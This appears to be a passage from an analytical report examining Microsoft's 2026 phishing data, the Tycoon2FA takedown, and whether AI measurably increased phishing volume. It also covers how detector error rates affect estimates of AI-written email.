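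Microsoft reported on 5 November that phishing rose sharply at the end of the third quarter, and that CAPTCHA-gated phishing recovered while QR-code phishing declined. The rise isn't by itself evidence of AI use, because a few campaigns can change the figures substantially. In April, for example, business email compromise more than doubled to nearly 9 million attacks, then fell by 62 percent in May. Microsoft attributed the spike to a small number of very large campaigns.

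In its analysis of the first two quarters, Microsoft attributed the changes mainly to phishing kits, takedowns and attackers' choice of file formats, and none of them to attackers' use of AI. Attackers switched between attachment types, apparently to find out which got past filters. In March, for example, the number of PDFs leading to CAPTCHA-gated pages more than quadrupled.

Microsoft gave the most credit to its own action against Tycoon2FA. In early March 2026, it worked with Europol and several companies to seize 330 of the service's domains. The number of emails linked to Tycoon2FA fell by 15 percent that month, 22 percent in April and 74 percent in May. By June it was 1.2 million, compared with a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025. No other service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale by then.

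Microsoft describes this as a 92 percent decline since the operation began, but its baseline is from 2025, and volume had already dropped substantially before March. January's volume was 54 percent below December's. Microsoft thought that drop might be due partly to the holidays and partly to its disruption of RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon2FA customers used to send emails. The monthly percentages still imply a very large decline, about 86 percent, when measured from February, the last month before the takedown.

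The takedown explains less of the wider decline. Tycoon2FA's share of CAPTCHA-gated phishing sites fell from 41 percent in March to 12 percent in June, and its share of QR-code campaigns fell from 20 to 14 percent. If Tycoon2FA's shares of the emails were roughly the same, its decline accounts for just under half of the drop in CAPTCHA-gated phishing and about a quarter of the drop in QR-code phishing. Other attackers also sent much less phishing, and Microsoft doesn't establish why.

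Microsoft's figures for the size of the service are hard to reconcile. In April, the company wrote that Tycoon2FA at its peak had accounted for roughly 62 percent of all phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. But 15.1 million emails is about half a percent of a monthly total close to 3 billion. The 62 percent presumably refers to a much narrower category of phishing, or counts something other than emails.

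The messages are better evidence about AI use than the totals. In the largest campaign Microsoft described for the first half of 2026, attackers sent more than 1.5 million emails to over 179,000 organisations on 17 March. The emails had little or no body text, so a language model would have had almost nothing to write. Most of the fake pages belonged to the Tycoon2FA kit, and others to Kratos and EvilTokens.

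Business email compromise depends more on language, but most attackers open with a generic message such as "Are you at your desk?" These messages made up 82 to 84 percent of first contacts in the first quarter and 87 to 92 percent in the second. Requests to pay an invoice, like the one sent to the furniture importer's clerk, made up less than 0.4 percent by June. Attackers don't need a language model to write a generic opening message. A model could be far more useful once the recipient replies, but Microsoft's figures cover only the first message.

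The attacker of 1 June reached tens of thousands of people with ordinary automation. A program inserted executives' names into standard texts, a commercial service delivered the emails to about 400 recipients a minute on average, and invisible images recorded who had opened them. The attacker wrote to shared mailboxes such as payroll and accounts, so did not need to research individual employees. Microsoft considered the operation too large to run by hand, but did not mention AI.

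The more modest version of Microsoft's claim could still be true. A group that once wrote ten tailored emails a day could write a thousand with AI, and the increase would not be noticeable in a monthly total of more than 2 billion. AI may also have replaced human writers without increasing the number of emails. And the totals include only phishing that Microsoft detected, so they would exclude any additional emails that AI helped get past its filters. Still, the data are evidence against the idea that AI had caused a visible surge in phishing by June 2026.

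Attackers were meanwhile moving beyond email. By the end of June, malicious calls through Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, were nearly ten times as common as in mid-2025. The callers mostly posed as technical support. Microsoft did not report that they used cloned or altered voices. The market for kits also continued after Tycoon2FA. In October, Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) announced the disruption of a Chinese-language network of kit operators and a marketplace that sold tools for large-scale phishing.

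### How much phishing AI writes

Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2026 don't separate AI-written emails from the rest. An estimate of the AI-written share would be a more direct test of the claim about scale, but it is difficult to make because a finished email rarely contains proof of who or what wrote it. Researchers can run a detector over a large collection of emails, then correct for its mistakes:

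$$s = \frac{f - b}{a - b}$$

Here *s* is the true share of AI-written emails and *f* is the share of all emails that the detector flags. The detector catches a proportion *a* of AI-written emails and mistakenly flags a proportion *b* of human-written ones.

Suppose a detector flags 13.5 percent of the emails in a collection and catches 90 percent of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of the human-written emails, the true share of AI-written emails is about 13 percent. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, the true share is 10 percent, and if it wrongly flags 10 percent, the true share is about 4 percent. A small uncertainty about the detector's error rate can therefore change the estimate threefold.

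Researchers can estimate *b* by testing the detector on phishing from before ChatGPT's release, but that estimate may be out of date because people's writing changes and some now imitate chatbots' style. The other rate, *a*, is harder to estimate because attackers use many models and can ask for an informal style. Very short emails also give a detector very little text to analyze. "Are you at your desk?" would look the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

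Even with a perfect detector, researchers would have to decide what counts as AI-written, since an attacker may have a model correct three words of their own draft or may rewrite half of a model's text. The share of phishing attributed to AI also depends on whether researchers count emails or distinct texts. If one group sends 1.5 million copies of a notice that a person wrote, and another sends 1,000 different emails that a model wrote, AI accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the emails but 99.9 percent of the distinct texts.

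The choice of emails can also distort estimates of how much phishing is written with AI, because collections of known phishing tend to miss the most convincing examples. If AI wrote many of those, the estimate will be too low. AI companies' records could fill part of the gap, but they usually don't show which of the generated texts users sent. Combining these records with email providers' data would give a better estimate, except for attackers who run their own models.
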